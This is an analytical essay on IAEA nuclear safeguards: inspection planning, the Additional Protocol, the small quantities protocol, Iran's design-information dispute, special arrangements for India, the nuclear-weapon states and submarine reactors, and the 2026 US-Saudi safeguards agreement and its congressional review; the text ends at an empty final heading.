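Two states can sign identical agreements and be inspected at very different rates, because the inspection ceilings allow one routine visit a year to a small research reactor and daily visits to a large reprocessing plant.

From the late 1980s the Secretariat planned inspections using internal rules called the Safeguards Criteria. These set deadlines for detecting a diversion, based on how quickly someone could turn the material into a weapon. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) gives the deadlines as one month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is not in irradiated fuel, three months for the same materials in irradiated fuel, and one year for material that needs further enrichment or irradiation. The Criteria also set target detection probabilities of 20, 50 or 90 per cent, depending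 on the type of material and the purpose of the inspection.

The difference between a 20 and a 90 per cent chance of detection matters to a plant operator. Suppose a store holds 100 identical containers and someone has emptied ten of them. Inspectors who open containers at random need to open three to have at least a 20 per cent chance of finding an empty one, and 20 to have a 90 per cent chance.

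Inspecting plutonium more often than natural uranium is reasonable, because a government could make a bomb from plutonium much sooner. The Criteria were fair in the sense that similar plants with similar material received similar inspections in every country. But they also assumed that any state might have everything else it needed to make a bomb. Inspectors treated a country with one reactor and no known ability to extract plutonium as if it might have a hidden reprocessing plant. Treating plants equally could therefore mean spending a lot of effort on countries that posed little risk.

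### Planning inspections for the whole state

The Secretariat's alternative is the state-level concept, under which it plans inspections for a country as a whole instead of adding up the requirements for each plant. It began using tailored plans for some countries in 2001 and introduced the term in its safeguards report for 2004. It made the change partly because of cost. In the five years before the 2014 report, the amount of nuclear material under safeguards grew by 14 per cent, and the number of facilities and other locations rose by 136.

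The planning has several steps:

1. The Secretariat starts with objectives that are the same for every state with a CSA: to detect diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared places, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country.
2. Analysts work out every technically plausible way in which the state could obtain material for a weapon. They do not judge whether it intends to do so.
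3. They set technical objectives for each route and rank them by importance.
4. They choose inspections and other measures to meet these objectives, and put them into a yearly plan.

A state with only a reactor could remove spent fuel and extract the plutonium at a secret plant. Detecting such a plant would be one of the technical objectives. The IAEA suggests that inspectors could take environmental samples at research institutions, use complementary access and study the country's published research.

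The Secretariat considers six "state-specific factors" in this work: the type of agreement and the Agency's latest conclusion about the state; its nuclear industry and technical capabilities; the quality of its accounting system; whether measures such as remote monitoring are practical there; its cooperation with the Agency; and the Agency's experience of working there. By 2014 the Agency had tailored plans for 53 states, including Japan, Germany, Ghana and Palau. All 53 states had an AP, and the Agency had concluded that all their nuclear material remained in peaceful use. NTI, an American non-profit, reports that the Agency finished updating these plans in 2016.

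### The objections to the state-level concept

Russia attacked the concept at a Board meeting in June 2012, surprising many present. Hibbs interviewed officials over the following months for *Russia's Safeguards Problem* (2012), and most thought the real dispute was about Russia's relations with the West. But he also found that some states feared the Agency would use the concept to get the benefits of the AP from countries that had not accepted it. Russia also wanted the concept to require the Board's approval, while the Secretariat held that it could decide for itself how to carry out agreements.

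The General Conference asked for a report in September 2012, but the Secretariat's first one, in 2013, did not settle the matter. Rockwood described the response as "decidedly vitriolic" and complained that some states were also questioning measures in place since the early 1990s. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2014), the Agency's changing names for its reforms confused governments, which also wondered whether it could check all the data it would need. The Secretariat held six technical meetings in 2014 and issued a second, much longer report that August.

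Russia made its fullest argument two months later, in *Statement by Russian Representative to the IAEA Grigory Berdennikov* (Berdennikov, 2014). Berdennikov said that under the old Criteria, each type of plant faced the same requirements in all states with the same legal obligations, "regardless of their affiliation or political system". He argued that if the Secretariat could vary inspections by country, it might come under pressure to punish some governments and reward others. Intelligence services could also feed it false allegations. He wanted the Agency to disclose the origin of any information it used, other than its own inspection data, and to defend that information before the Board.

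Berdennikov objected in particular to the factors on cooperation and past experience, because they depended on the Secretariat's opinion. He also thought "related technical capabilities" could cover almost anything.

In its 2014 report, the Secretariat replied that the concept gave neither side new rights or obligations. It promised to use uniform procedures for all states with the same type of agreement, to have a committee review each new plan, and to exclude political considerations. For states without the Agency's broader conclusion that all their material was in peaceful use, the Agency would still check declared plants mainly through activities based on the old Criteria. The IAEA also said it did not aim to move inspection effort from one group of states to another.

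These assurances answer some of the objections. Inspections had never depended only on the type of plant, because INFCIRC/153 already required the Agency to consider the quality of a state's accounts and the nature of its nuclear industry. Some of what counts as cooperation can also be checked, such as whether reports arrive on time. But the Secretariat has to judge how helpful a government was in resolving an anomaly. Berdennikov's objection to the breadth of the six factors also has some merit, because the Secretariat calls the list exhaustive but defines some of the factors only by giving examples.

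The tailored plans are also internal documents. A government can discuss its own inspections with the Agency, but it can't compare its plan with a neighbour's to see whether the procedures were applied evenly. Russia has not dropped its objection. At the 2026 NPT Review Conference, its delegate Mikhail Kondratenkov called the use of these plans "merely an experiment" until the Board had considered and decided on a full report (*Statement by Mr. Mikhail Kondratenkov*).

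### Is the Additional Protocol voluntary?

The AP raises a different question about equality, because some states have accepted much wider inspections than others under the same article of the NPT. Kondratenkov insisted that signing an AP must remain "entirely voluntary". Brazil and Argentina, which have uranium enrichment programmes, are among the most important states without one.

Argentina and Brazil point out that they already have a CSA, which is what Article III requires. They have also inspected each other's nuclear plants since the early 1990s through a joint agency, ABACC, and consider this an additional assurance that most countries do not offer. Brazil also objects on grounds of fairness. Its 2008 National Defence Strategy ruled out accepting additions to the NPT's restrictions until the nuclear-weapon states had made progress on disarmament. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group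 gave the two countries some support when it set conditions for selling enrichment and reprocessing technology that accepted a regional accounting arrangement in place of an AP for the time being.

The European Union and others call a CSA together with an AP the current standard for verification. Their best argument is that without an AP, the IAEA concludes only that a state's declared material remains in peaceful use, because it lacks the tools to give credible assurance that nothing is hidden. Iraq hid a nuclear weapons program while its declared material was under safeguards. ABACC's inspections do not fully solve this problem, because they do not give the IAEA the AP's rights of access.

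On the legal question, however, Brazil and Argentina have the stronger case. The 1997 model sets out what an AP must contain but does not require any state to sign one. Supporters of the AP have usually written about signing as voluntary. In the NPT Preparatory Committee's *Chairman's Working Paper* (1998), the parties provisionally agreed to "urge" all states with safeguards agreements to conclude an AP as quickly as possible, a word they would be unlikely to use for an existing duty.

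### The same duties for strong and weak

The same working paper urged the nuclear-weapon states to include only the measures that they themselves had identified as useful. This followed the model's foreword, but it meant the states with the largest nuclear weapons programmes could choose their terms while Brazil was being pressed to accept every article.

The inequality comes from the NPT itself. The Vienna research centre VCDNP (2024) explains that Article III requires non-nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China accept inspections only through voluntary offers. Inspecting their civilian plants could not show that they had no nuclear weapons, so the IAEA has a practical reason to spend less effort there. That reason does not remove the commercial disadvantage that worried West Germany and Japan. Japan must open a plutonium store to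 inspection, but the IAEA inspects a similar civilian store in the United States only if the American government lists it as eligible and the Agency then selects it.

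## What happens when a standard text proves faulty?

When the IAEA Board corrects a model text, the correction applies only to future agreements. Agreements already in force are treaties, and each one keeps the old wording until the state and the Agency change it. A mistake in a model can spread to dozens of countries before anyone notices it, and the Agency must then agree a correction with each state separately. The small quantities protocol (SQP) shows how long this can take.

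### A protocol for countries with little to inspect

The Agency standardised the SQP in 1974 for states with little or no nuclear material. A state could have one if it kept no nuclear material in a facility and held no more than the amounts that a comprehensive safeguards agreement (CSA) lets any state exempt. These include ten tonnes of natural uranium, twenty tonnes of thorium and one kilogram of plutonium. Enriched uranium shares the one-kilogram limit with plutonium, but on a sliding scale:

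- At 20 per cent enrichment or more, the weight is multiplied by the enrichment. A state could hold 1.1 kg at 90 per cent, or 5 kg at 20 per cent.
- Below 20 per cent, the weight is multiplied by five times the square of the enrichment. At 3 per cent, each kilogram counts as 5 × 0.03² = 0.0045 kg, so a state could hold about 222 kg.

The original protocol suspended nearly all of Part II of the CSA, which contains the inspection procedures. The state still promised not to divert material to weapons, and it reported certain imports and exports once a year. It also had to tell the Agency six months before putting nuclear material into a facility. But it did not have to send an initial report listing its nuclear material, and the Agency had no right to inspect.

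This made the protocol circular. A state was excused from inspection because it had very little material, but the Agency could not verify that without a report or an inspection. The limits were also substantial, since the IAEA counts ten tonnes of natural uranium as a significant quantity. Turning that uranium into a bomb would require a reactor or an enrichment plant. Either would end the suspension, but the Agency would have had to rely on the government to report it.

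In September 2005 the Board decided that the original SQP was a weakness in the safeguards system and approved a revised text. The revised text again requires an initial report and restores the Agency's right to make ad hoc and special inspections, but routine inspections remain suspended. A state must also tell the Agency as soon as it decides to build a facility, and a state that has or plans a facility no longer qualifies for an SQP.

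The Board had approved Saudi Arabia's SQP, which used the original text, in June 2005, three months before the decision. That version took effect in January 2009, more than three years after the Board had identified the fault. Saudi Arabia later started building a small research reactor near Riyadh, and under the old protocol the Agency had no right to inspect the site during construction.

### Replacing the old protocols

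The Board could write one revised text for all SQP states but could not impose it on them, so it authorised the Director General to exchange letters with each state to bring the new terms into effect. A state with a reactor, or plans for one, could instead rescind its SQP and accept the full procedures of its CSA.

| Date | States with an operative SQP on the original text | Source |
|---|---|---|
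| End of 2023 | About 21 | Calculated by adding the six states that changed in 2024 |
| End of 2024 | 15 | IAEA |
| May 2025 | 14 | Working paper for the NPT's Preparatory Committee |
| 30 June 2025 | 13 | IAEA |
| June 2026 | At least one, and presumably no more than 13 | EU statement to the Board |

According to the IAEA, Fiji, Mongolia, Oman and Sierra Leone amended their protocols in 2024, and Bolivia and Saudi Arabia rescinded theirs. The number of old protocols fell by about eight between the end of 2023 and the middle of 2025, or about 5.3 a year. If that rate continued, the last one would disappear around the end of 2027, though the states that have waited longest may not act at the same rate.

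The rate since 2005 is harder to calculate, but it has an approximate upper limit. By the IAEA's count, 86 states had operative SQPs on the revised text in mid-2025. Even if all of them had started with the original text, that would be 86 amendments in just under twenty years, or about 4.4 a year. The real average was lower, because some states, such as Timor-Leste, had the revised text from the start. (This calculation leaves out states that rescinded their protocols.)

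Most of these governments had little to gain by acting quickly, because an amendment required them to write a new report and exposed them to inspections they had previously avoided. Saudi Arabia and Bolivia had a stronger reason to act because both were building research reactors, and loading the fuel would have ended the suspension anyway. Saudi Arabia's amendment left some questions about access open, since its proposed nuclear deal with the United States allows inspections only at declared sites, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*.

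### No conclusion for states on the old text

Each year the IAEA publishes its conclusions about the states it inspects. For a long time these conclusions also covered states with the original SQP, although the Agency had very little evidence about them. It stopped including those states in 2024, according to *Strengthening the International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards* (2025), an NPT Preparatory Committee working paper from 47 governments and the European Union.

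The IAEA's first reason is that the old text suspends both the initial report and the Agency's right to verify, so any conclusion would have a weak basis. Its second is the "significant lapse of time" since 2005, during which these states could have accepted the new terms.

For 2024 the IAEA drew conclusions for 175 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards. The other 15 were the states that still had the original, faulty SQP. Fourteen of them also lacked an Additional Protocol (AP), the Agency's main remedy for the limits of the CSA itself, which would have given inspectors additional access. The Agency drew a conclusion for 136 of the 137 states with both a CSA and an AP, and for 31 of the 45 with a CSA alone.

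These states have not broken their agreements by keeping the terms they signed, and the Agency does not accuse them of anything by drawing no conclusion. But the lack of a conclusion gives them a reason to update their protocols, and the Agency could introduce this practice without asking them. It is unclear whether it has led any state to act sooner. Four states amended their protocols in 2024, which is within the upper limit for the long-run average, and the two that rescinded theirs had reactors to consider, which may explain their decisions.

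In June 2026 the EU again urged the remaining states to update their protocols or give them up.

### Changing a deadline in the Subsidiary Arrangements

The Agency had an easier way to correct the rule on new nuclear plants. A CSA requires a state to provide a new plant's design "as early as possible" before nuclear material arrives, but leaves the exact deadline to Code 3.1 of the Subsidiary Arrangements. The version the Agency used from the 1970s normally set that deadline at 180 days before the plant first received nuclear material.

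A large plant takes years to build, so a government could have almost finished one before it had to tell the Agency. By then inspectors would find it difficult to check hidden pipework or ask for changes to make the plant easier to monitor. A government could also build a plant in secret without breaking the rule, as long as it reported the plant before the deadline.

In February 1992, after the discoveries in Iraq, the Board changed the deadline for providing design information. Modified Code 3.1 requires a state to provide it as soon as the state decides to build a plant or authorises its construction, and to report later changes to the design. The safeguards agreements did not need amending, but both sides must agree to changes in the Subsidiary Arrangements, so the Agency had to obtain each state's acceptance by exchanging letters.

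Iran was one of the last countries with a sizeable nuclear programme to accept the modified code. It did so in February 2003, eleven years after the Board's decision and in the same month that the Director General first visited the enrichment plant Iran was building at Natanz. Iran had not told the Agency about the plant before an opposition group revealed it in 2002, and it could argue that the old deadline did not yet require it to do so.

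On 29 March 2007, days after the UN Security Council tightened sanctions, Iran told the Agency that it was suspending the modified code and returning to the 180-day rule. It argued that its parliament had never ratified the change. The Agency replied that Iran could not alter agreed Subsidiary Arrangements by itself and that the safeguards agreement contained no procedure for suspending them.

The difference mattered in September 2009, when Iran disclosed a second enrichment plant, at Fordow near Qom. Iran said construction had begun in the second half of 2007, after its letter. It had not yet brought nuclear material into the plant, so it claimed to be reporting earlier than the old rule required. The Agency held that the modified code still applied and that Iran should have reported Fordow when it decided to build it.

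The Agency's position on the code was strong, but the consequences of ignoring the code were less certain. In March 2009 its legal adviser told the Board that Iran was acting inconsistently with its Subsidiary Arrangements. But the adviser found it difficult to call this a breach of the safeguards agreement, because for many years before 1992 the Agency had accepted the 180-day rule as meeting the same article. A state that breaks the modified code may therefore not be violating its safeguards agreement. This weakness came from making the repair in a subordinate document.

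Iran applied the modified code again from January 2016, under its nuclear deal with the major powers. It stopped in February 2021, and the Agency gave the same answer as in 2007.

Since then, the problem has grown well beyond Code 3.1. In a June 2026 statement published by Iran Watch, the Director General of the IAEA (2026) reported that the Agency had had no access for almost a year to the declared facilities affected by the June 2025 attacks, and that it could not verify 440 kg of highly enriched uranium. The only recent inspection was at the Bushehr power plant. The EU told the Board that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement "under any circumstances". Few lawyers would dispute this, but inspectors still had no access to the other sites.

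### May the Agency look for undeclared material?

A third possibility is to decide that the existing text already allows what the Agency needs. This matters most for undeclared material. Inspectors can check that a state's declaration is correct by comparing it with the material they find. There is a long-running dispute over whether INFCIRC/153 also lets them check that the declaration is complete, by looking for material the state has left out.

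Both sides can find support in Article 2 of the standard agreement. It gives the Agency "the right and the obligation to ensure" that safeguards apply to "all" nuclear material in peaceful activities, but "in accordance with the terms of this Agreement".

Supporters of the wider reading, among them the former IAEA lawyer Laura Rockwood, emphasise the word "all". If the Agency could examine only declared material, a government could exclude a store of plutonium from the agreement by not declaring it. Supporters also cite the Agency's right to make special inspections. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, the United States argued at the September 1991 General Conference that the standard agreement had long provided for special inspections of undeclared facilities.

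The Board has acted on the wider reading. In February 1993 it called on North Korea, which had a CSA but no AP, to accept a special inspection of two sites it had not declared as nuclear facilities. When North Korea refused, the Board reported it to the Security Council. In late 2024 the Board requested an assessment of the "possible presence or use of undeclared nuclear material" in Iran, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Iran had stopped applying its AP more than three years earlier, so the Board was relying on the CSA.

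Opponents argue that the Agency's general duty does not expand its specific powers, and INFCIRC/153 confines routine inspectors to strategic points. Arms Control Law's *Additional Protocol Negotiating History* (2014), a blog post replying to Rockwood, adds that governments would not have had to negotiate the AP in the 1990s if the CSA had already given the Agency the authority it needed to look for undeclared material. The post also objects that a history Rockwood cites contains little about what countries other than the United States thought in 1970.

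The post relies on Rosenthal and colleagues' account of the debates before the Additional Protocol. In March 1995, France, speaking for the European Union, told the Board that measures beyond existing agreements would need an "additional, explicit and voluntary commitment" from each state. Sudan, speaking for the Group of 77 developing countries, also thought that several proposals required new authority. The Secretariat said that states could allow extra measures voluntarily, but it wanted something more stable because a state could withdraw its permission.

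Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that governments either wanted explicit new authority or were willing to assume it was needed. They also think the AP's existence suggests, politically if not legally, that the Agency cannot use the AP's measures in a country that has not accepted it.

This is good evidence about the AP's measures, such as visits to equipment factories, but weaker evidence about whether the Agency may look for undeclared material at all. The Secretariat's two readings in 1995 both allowed for a duty to check that nothing was missing, but differed on whether that duty implied the powers needed to carry it out. Germany's position shows how a government could separate the two issues. In 1993 it told the Board that existing agreements probably did not cover most of the new arrangements under discussion. In December 1995 it argued that the right to make special inspections already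 allowed the Agency to deal effectively with serious cases, without additional legal powers. The debates of the 1990s also can't show what the delegates who wrote INFCIRC/153 intended twenty-five years earlier.

The wider reading seems right about the Agency's duty, and the narrower one about most of its powers. Under a CSA alone, the Agency can study satellite images and published research, question a government about what it finds and request a special inspection. It cannot demand the declarations or short-notice access that the AP provides. The governments' 2025 NPT Preparatory Committee paper takes much the same position. It says that the Agency must verify that declarations are complete, but can do so fully only with both a CSA and an AP.

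### Which repair works best?

Each method is ranked from 1 (best) to 3 (worst) on speed, legal certainty and how much new consent it needs. The rankings are judgements based on these three cases.

| Method | Speed | New consent needed | Legal certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreting the existing text | 1. The Board demanded a special inspection in North Korea within eighteen months of the report on Iraq | 1. None formally, though the Board must support the reading | 3. States and lawyers still dispute the extent of the Agency's powers |
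| Changing the Subsidiary Arrangements | 2. Iran, a late case, took eleven years | 2. Each state's agreement, by letter | 2. The new rule is binding, but breaking it may not breach the safeguards agreement |
| Replacing the SQP | 3. Some states still had the original text after more than twenty years | 3. Each state's agreement, by letter, and in some countries probably domestic approval | 1. The new terms have the same force as the agreement |

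The methods that need the least consent are the fastest but the easiest to challenge. Iran could dispute a change its parliament had not ratified, whereas a government that has signed revised terms can hardly deny accepting them. An AP also gives the Agency clear rights, but it requires a new treaty with each state, and 47 states with safeguards agreements had no AP in force in mid-2025, according to the IAEA.

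The Agency used letters for both modified Code 3.1 and the revised SQP, so the form of the repair does not fully explain the difference in speed. The two changes also affected different governments. A country with no plans for a new plant could accept an earlier deadline for submitting design information with no immediate burden, while a country with an old SQP had to take on duties it had never carried out, often with only a few officials to do the work.

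States can also consent in advance, as they do when they accept the AP's clause on updating its lists. If the 1974 SQP had contained a similar clause, the Board could have restored the initial report and the right to inspect in every SQP state at once. But governments, especially those not on the Board, might have been less willing to sign a protocol that the Board could tighten later.

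## Which states obtained terms of their own, and what did they get?

The IAEA has departed from its standard texts for the five nuclear-weapon states and for India. It is discussing special arrangements with Australia and Brazil, which both plan to operate nuclear-powered submarines. In October 2026 the United States and Saudi Arabia asked it to carry out a safeguards agreement they had negotiated with each other, in place of an Additional Protocol (AP).

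### The nuclear-weapon states

The NPT does not require the United States, Russia, Britain, France or China to accept any inspections, so they could decide how much to offer. In December 1967, while governments were still negotiating the treaty, President Lyndon Johnson offered to open American civilian plants to the IAEA, and Britain made a similar offer within days. Both governments hoped to persuade West Germany and Japan that inspections would not put their industries at a disadvantage. The resulting voluntary offer agreements took effect in 1978 for Britain, 1980 for the United States, 1981 for France, 1985 for the Soviet Union and 1989 for China.

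The nuclear-weapon states' agreements take their inspection procedures largely from INFCIRC/153 but cover much less. The American agreement excludes facilities "associated with activities with direct national security significance", and the United States decides which facilities those are. It gives the Agency a list of the rest and can later remove a facility from the list. Japan has no such right under its comprehensive safeguards agreement (CSA).

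The five states' APs differ more from one another. The American protocol repeats the model's measures but adds a national security exclusion, and the United States again decides when it applies. China's mainly requires reports on its nuclear dealings with non-nuclear-weapon states. Such reports are probably the most useful part of these protocols, since they can help the Agency notice a hidden programme in a country that bought equipment.

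These terms place little burden on the five governments. The Agency selects only a few of the plants they offer, and its yearly conclusions for these countries cover only the material in the selected plants.

### India

India never joined the NPT and tested nuclear weapons in 1974 and 1998. After the Nuclear Suppliers Group made comprehensive safeguards a condition of sale in 1992, India could buy very little abroad and ran short of uranium for its reactors. But the United States wanted India as a strategic partner, and several suppliers wanted to sell it reactors. In 2005 the two governments agreed that India would separate its civilian plants from its military ones and put the civilian ones under inspection. In return, the United States would seek to reopen trade.

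The Board approved India's safeguards agreement on 1 August 2008, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its condition the following month. The agreement builds on INFCIRC/66, the older item-specific system, and applies only to facilities that India places on a list. India planned to list 14 of its 22 power reactors. The agreement did not cover the others or India's weapons plants.

India accepted firmer terms than the United States in one respect, because it cannot take a plant off the list on its own. Safeguards on a listed reactor normally end only when India and the Agency agree that it is no longer usable for nuclear work. However, the preamble says India may take "corrective measures" to keep its reactors running if foreign fuel supplies stop. The agreement does not define them, so India could argue that they include withdrawing a reactor from safeguards.

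India's AP, which took effect in 2014, deals mainly with reports on exports and does not provide for complementary access, the short-notice visits central to the model. The Arms Control Association (2026), an American group that campaigns against the spread of nuclear weapons, notes that critics consider India's AP a weak version of the model. Because India is outside the NPT, the Board's instruction to include every measure did not apply.

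The exemption let India import uranium for its civilian reactors, which critics said would free more of its own uranium for weapons. It also gave Pakistan grounds to ask for the same treatment. American companies were expected to sell India reactors, but according to the Arms Control Association, none has done so since the deal.

### Submarine reactors

Article 14 of the standard agreement sets the conditions under which a state may withdraw material from safeguards to use it in submarine reactors or for another military purpose that the NPT permits. The state must promise not to use the material in weapons and must confirm that the use does not break a promise to a supplier. It then makes an arrangement with the Agency that identifies, as far as possible, how long or in what circumstances safeguards will not apply. It must keep the Agency informed of the material's total quantity and composition.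 Safeguards resume when the material returns to peaceful use.

Article 14 leaves most of the details open, including what inspectors may check before the fuel goes into a submarine or after it comes out, and whether the Board has to approve the arrangement. The arrangement must not involve any approval of the military activity or classified knowledge of it. No state has yet completed such an arrangement, so the first one will probably influence the rest.

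Australia plans to acquire submarines under AUKUS, its 2021 partnership with the United States and Britain. The submarines' reactors will use weapons-grade uranium, but they will arrive as sealed units, and Australia has promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel. Australia also has an AP and a good record with the Agency, which strengthens its case for a workable arrangement. The *EU Statement at the IAEA Board of Governors on Naval Nuclear Propulsion* (2025) described Australia and the Agency as still developing a safeguards approach that November. China has argued that the arrangement will set a precedent, so all the Agency's members should settle the matter together.

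Brazil is designing its own submarine and enriches its own uranium, so no supplier can impose conditions on the fuel. It began formal talks with the IAEA in 2022. The rules are in Article 13 of its agreement with Argentina, their joint inspectorate ABACC and the IAEA. That article explicitly mentions submarines and calls for "special procedures". Brazil has no Additional Protocol, so the IAEA would have fewer ways to check that fuel assigned to a submarine had not gone elsewhere. Brazil and Australia are negotiating separately and could get different terms, and Brazil would have good reason to object if Australia's were more generous.

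### Saudi Arabia's agreement with the United States

The United States must have a nuclear cooperation agreement with a country before American companies can export reactors and certain other nuclear technology there. These are called 123 agreements, after Section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act. The United States and Saudi Arabia signed one in July 2026, together with a bilateral safeguards agreement (U.S. Department of Energy, *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*, 2026).

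The talks had gone on for more than a decade, partly because Saudi Arabia refused to accept an AP or give up enrichment. It had leverage because it could buy its two planned large power reactors elsewhere, and it had already invited bids from Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies. Saudi officials have also objected that an AP could let non-Muslims into Islam's holy sites, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *What a US-Saudi Arabia Nuclear Agreement Could Mean*, a collection of comments by Columbia University scholars. The model AP already makes some allowance for this, because a state that cannot admit inspectors to an undeclared place may try to satisfy the Agency by other means.

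Saudi Arabia's CSA has been in force since January 2009, although the Arms Control Association dates it to 2024. Saudi Arabia gave up its small quantities protocol that year, with effect from 31 December, as UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, records. Routine inspections under the CSA will therefore apply to Saudi plants whatever happens to the deal with the United States.

The new agreement adds to the CSA, and much of it resembles the AP. The table compares the agreement with the model, using the provisions the Arms Control Association has quoted and described. The Association opposes the deal, and it infers some of its readings from what the agreement leaves out.

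| Subject | Model Additional Protocol | US-Saudi safeguards agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Sites covered | All nuclear sites, other declared places, and anywhere else the Agency specifies | "Covered sites", where the two countries cooperate on conversion, enrichment, fuel fabrication, reprocessing or related research |
| Declarations | Buildings on nuclear sites, research, equipment factories, exports and ten-year plans, for the whole country | Similar subjects, but mostly limited to covered sites and cooperation with the United States; a ten-year plan |
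| Deadlines | 180 days, then yearly updates | The same |
| Notice of visits | 24 hours, or two hours or less if inspectors are already on the site | 24 hours, or two hours if inspectors are already on the site |
| Undeclared locations | Access to resolve a question or inconsistency | No clear right of access; both governments "immediately consult" the Agency if a visit to a covered site does not settle a question |
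| Research without nuclear material | Reports on state-backed research, with access to resolve questions | No access to places such as centrifuge laboratories where there is no nuclear material |
| Uranium mines and mills | Declarations and access | Apparently excluded if Saudi Arabia runs them alone |
| Environmental sampling | At specific locations, and over wide areas once the Board approves the technique | At specific locations only |
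| Board approval | For each state's protocol | Before any cooperative nuclear activities begin |

Inspectors at a covered site would have nearly the same rights as under an AP. They could arrive at short notice, take samples and check whether Saudi Arabia's information was complete as well as correct. The bilateral terms may be stricter than the model on imports, because Saudi Arabia must report what it receives from the United States, while the model requires an importing state to confirm a shipment only if the Agency asks.

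The differences outside covered sites matter more, though not equally. Losing wide-area sampling matters little for now, because under the model the Agency can't use it until the Board approves it. The gap on research is more serious, because centrifuge work can advance a long way without any uranium. Without a right to visit undeclared places, the Agency would also lack the main tool that governments gave it after Iraq.

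### Is a weaker agreement better than none?

The administration says the agreements uphold "the highest standards of nuclear safety and nonproliferation". In a November 2025 report to Congress, quoted in PBS's *Proposed Saudi-U.S. deal could allow uranium enrichment, arms control experts warn*, it argued that a deal would advance American security and win back business lost to competitors. Supporters in the Senate add that Saudi Arabia would otherwise buy from China.

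Energy Secretary Chris Wright also suggested that only two of America's nuclear partners had committed to an AP. Menton (2026), in *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*, points out that he seemed to be confusing the AP with the "gold standard", under which a country also gives up enrichment and reprocessing. Of the 26 agreements in force, only those with the United Arab Emirates and Taiwan meet that standard. Only two partners, Argentina and Brazil, lack an AP, and ABACC inspects both. The rarity of the gold standard therefore does not support the administration's case for leaving out the AP.

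One of the Columbia scholars makes a better argument for the deal. Saudi Arabia has agreed to the "core elements" of the AP, the IAEA will carry out the inspections, and the United States keeps an effective veto over enrichment. The two governments must complete a two-year study before they decide whether to allow enrichment. If they do, the limit would be 5 per cent, and it could rise to 20 per cent after a second study.

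The Agency's Director General, Rafael Grossi, also supports the terms. Al-Monitor's *US Saudi nuclear agreement 'satisfactory'* (2026) reports that he told the Board in November that Saudi Arabia would give the Agency information on "any sites" in the kingdom for enrichment, reprocessing, conversion or fuel fabrication, and would let inspectors visit them. That sounds broader than the clause quoted by the Arms Control Association, which refers to work done under the deal with the United States.

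The two descriptions would mean much the same thing if Saudi Arabia worked only with the United States. Reports suggest that it has promised to do so, but the details appear to be in two confidential letters. According to a November 2026 brief from the Arms Control Association, reporting on one letter indicates that Saudi Arabia could use foreign companies if they offered better terms. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Saudi Arabia could enrich uranium alone or with another partner after ten years if the study does not support an American-built enrichment plant. A plant built that way would presumably fall outside the bilateral agreement, although the CSA would still cover it.

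A second Columbia scholar calls this gap a potentially "fatal flaw". The Agency could not reach its broader conclusion that all nuclear material in Saudi Arabia was in peaceful use, because inspectors could not go beyond declared places. It could request a special inspection under the CSA, but a state might refuse, as North Korea did in 1993. Critics are particularly worried because Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman has said that Saudi Arabia would seek a bomb if Iran developed one. The Arms Control Association acknowledges that there is no evidence Saudi Arabia has broken the NPT.

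The deal may also weaken the AP elsewhere. APLN's *Nuclear Safeguards Must Be Strengthened, Not Compromised* reports that 55 of the 65 non-nuclear-weapon states with nuclear facilities have accepted the AP. The political scientist Scott Sagan expects other exporters to "cut deals with their friends as well", according to CISAC's *Scott Sagan quoted for the New York Times*. Menton adds that the United Arab Emirates, which accepted an AP and a ban on enrichment, can seek to revise its agreement if a neighbour gets more permissive terms from the United States.

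The bilateral agreement is better than a CSA alone and could be a reasonable second choice if Saudi Arabia would otherwise buy its reactors elsewhere. The argument about rival suppliers is weaker for enrichment technology, because Russia and China have not sold it to Saudi Arabia and both belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose non-binding guidelines call for an AP or a regional arrangement before such a sale. The administration's reference to the "highest standards" is hard to defend when most comparable countries have accepted stricter terms.

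### Proposals for narrowing the gap

Congress could require Saudi Arabia to conclude an Additional Protocol before it receives American technology. This would let reactor negotiations continue while keeping some pressure on Saudi Arabia, but Saudi Arabia might turn to another supplier. As a precedent, the Arms Control Association notes that Congress once made export licences for China conditional on a certification about China's nonproliferation record. The Association also wants the administration to publish the confidential letters, which would at least show the extent of the promise to work with American companies.

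Menton suggests that Congress ask how the parties will define covered sites, whether additional safeguards would apply to plants built without American help, and who will pay. The agreement provides for the Agency to be reimbursed, but the United States and Saudi Arabia only "may contribute". Clearly extending the safeguards to plants built with other suppliers could close much of the gap without using the AP's name, though inspectors would still need a right to visit undeclared places.

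The Columbia collection also includes a recommendation to supply large reactors that use fuel enriched to about 5 per cent, because the Agency has long experience of inspecting them. This would reduce the risk from American technology but would not help the Agency find a secret plant.

The Board also has some influence, because cooperative nuclear work can't begin until it approves the safeguards agreement. The scholar who warned of a fatal flaw thinks the Board should consider what the terms add to the CSA, and whether the Agency should take part in inspections weaker than those under an AP. Refusing approval would be awkward after Grossi's endorsement, and if Saudi Arabia then found another supplier, inspectors would have only the CSA.

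### Congress's review

Under the Atomic Energy Act, an agreement of this kind takes effect after 90 days of continuous congressional session unless Congress passes a resolution against it. A president can veto the resolution, so opponents usually need two thirds of both houses. The administration submitted the Saudi agreement on 24 August 2026, and Senators Jeff Merkley and Ed Markey introduced a resolution of disapproval on 15 October.

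On 8 December the Senate voted 50 to 49 against taking up the resolution (Zengerle, 2026, *US Senate narrowly rejects bid to stop Trump's Saudi nuclear deal*). Three Republicans voted with the Democrats to take it up. One Democrat was absent after a stroke, but his vote would only have produced a tie, which defeats a motion. The vote left the agreement on course to take effect on 14 December, according to Inquisitr's *Senate defeats Democratic bid to block Trump's Saudi nuclear deal, 50-49* (2026).

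Democrats won both houses in the November elections, and the resolution's sponsors plan to return to the issue when the new Congress meets. They could try to attach conditions to exports, though Trump could veto those too. Trump has also said the deal depends on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel. The agreement contains no such condition, but White House officials still insist on it, according to AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026).

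### What the four cases share

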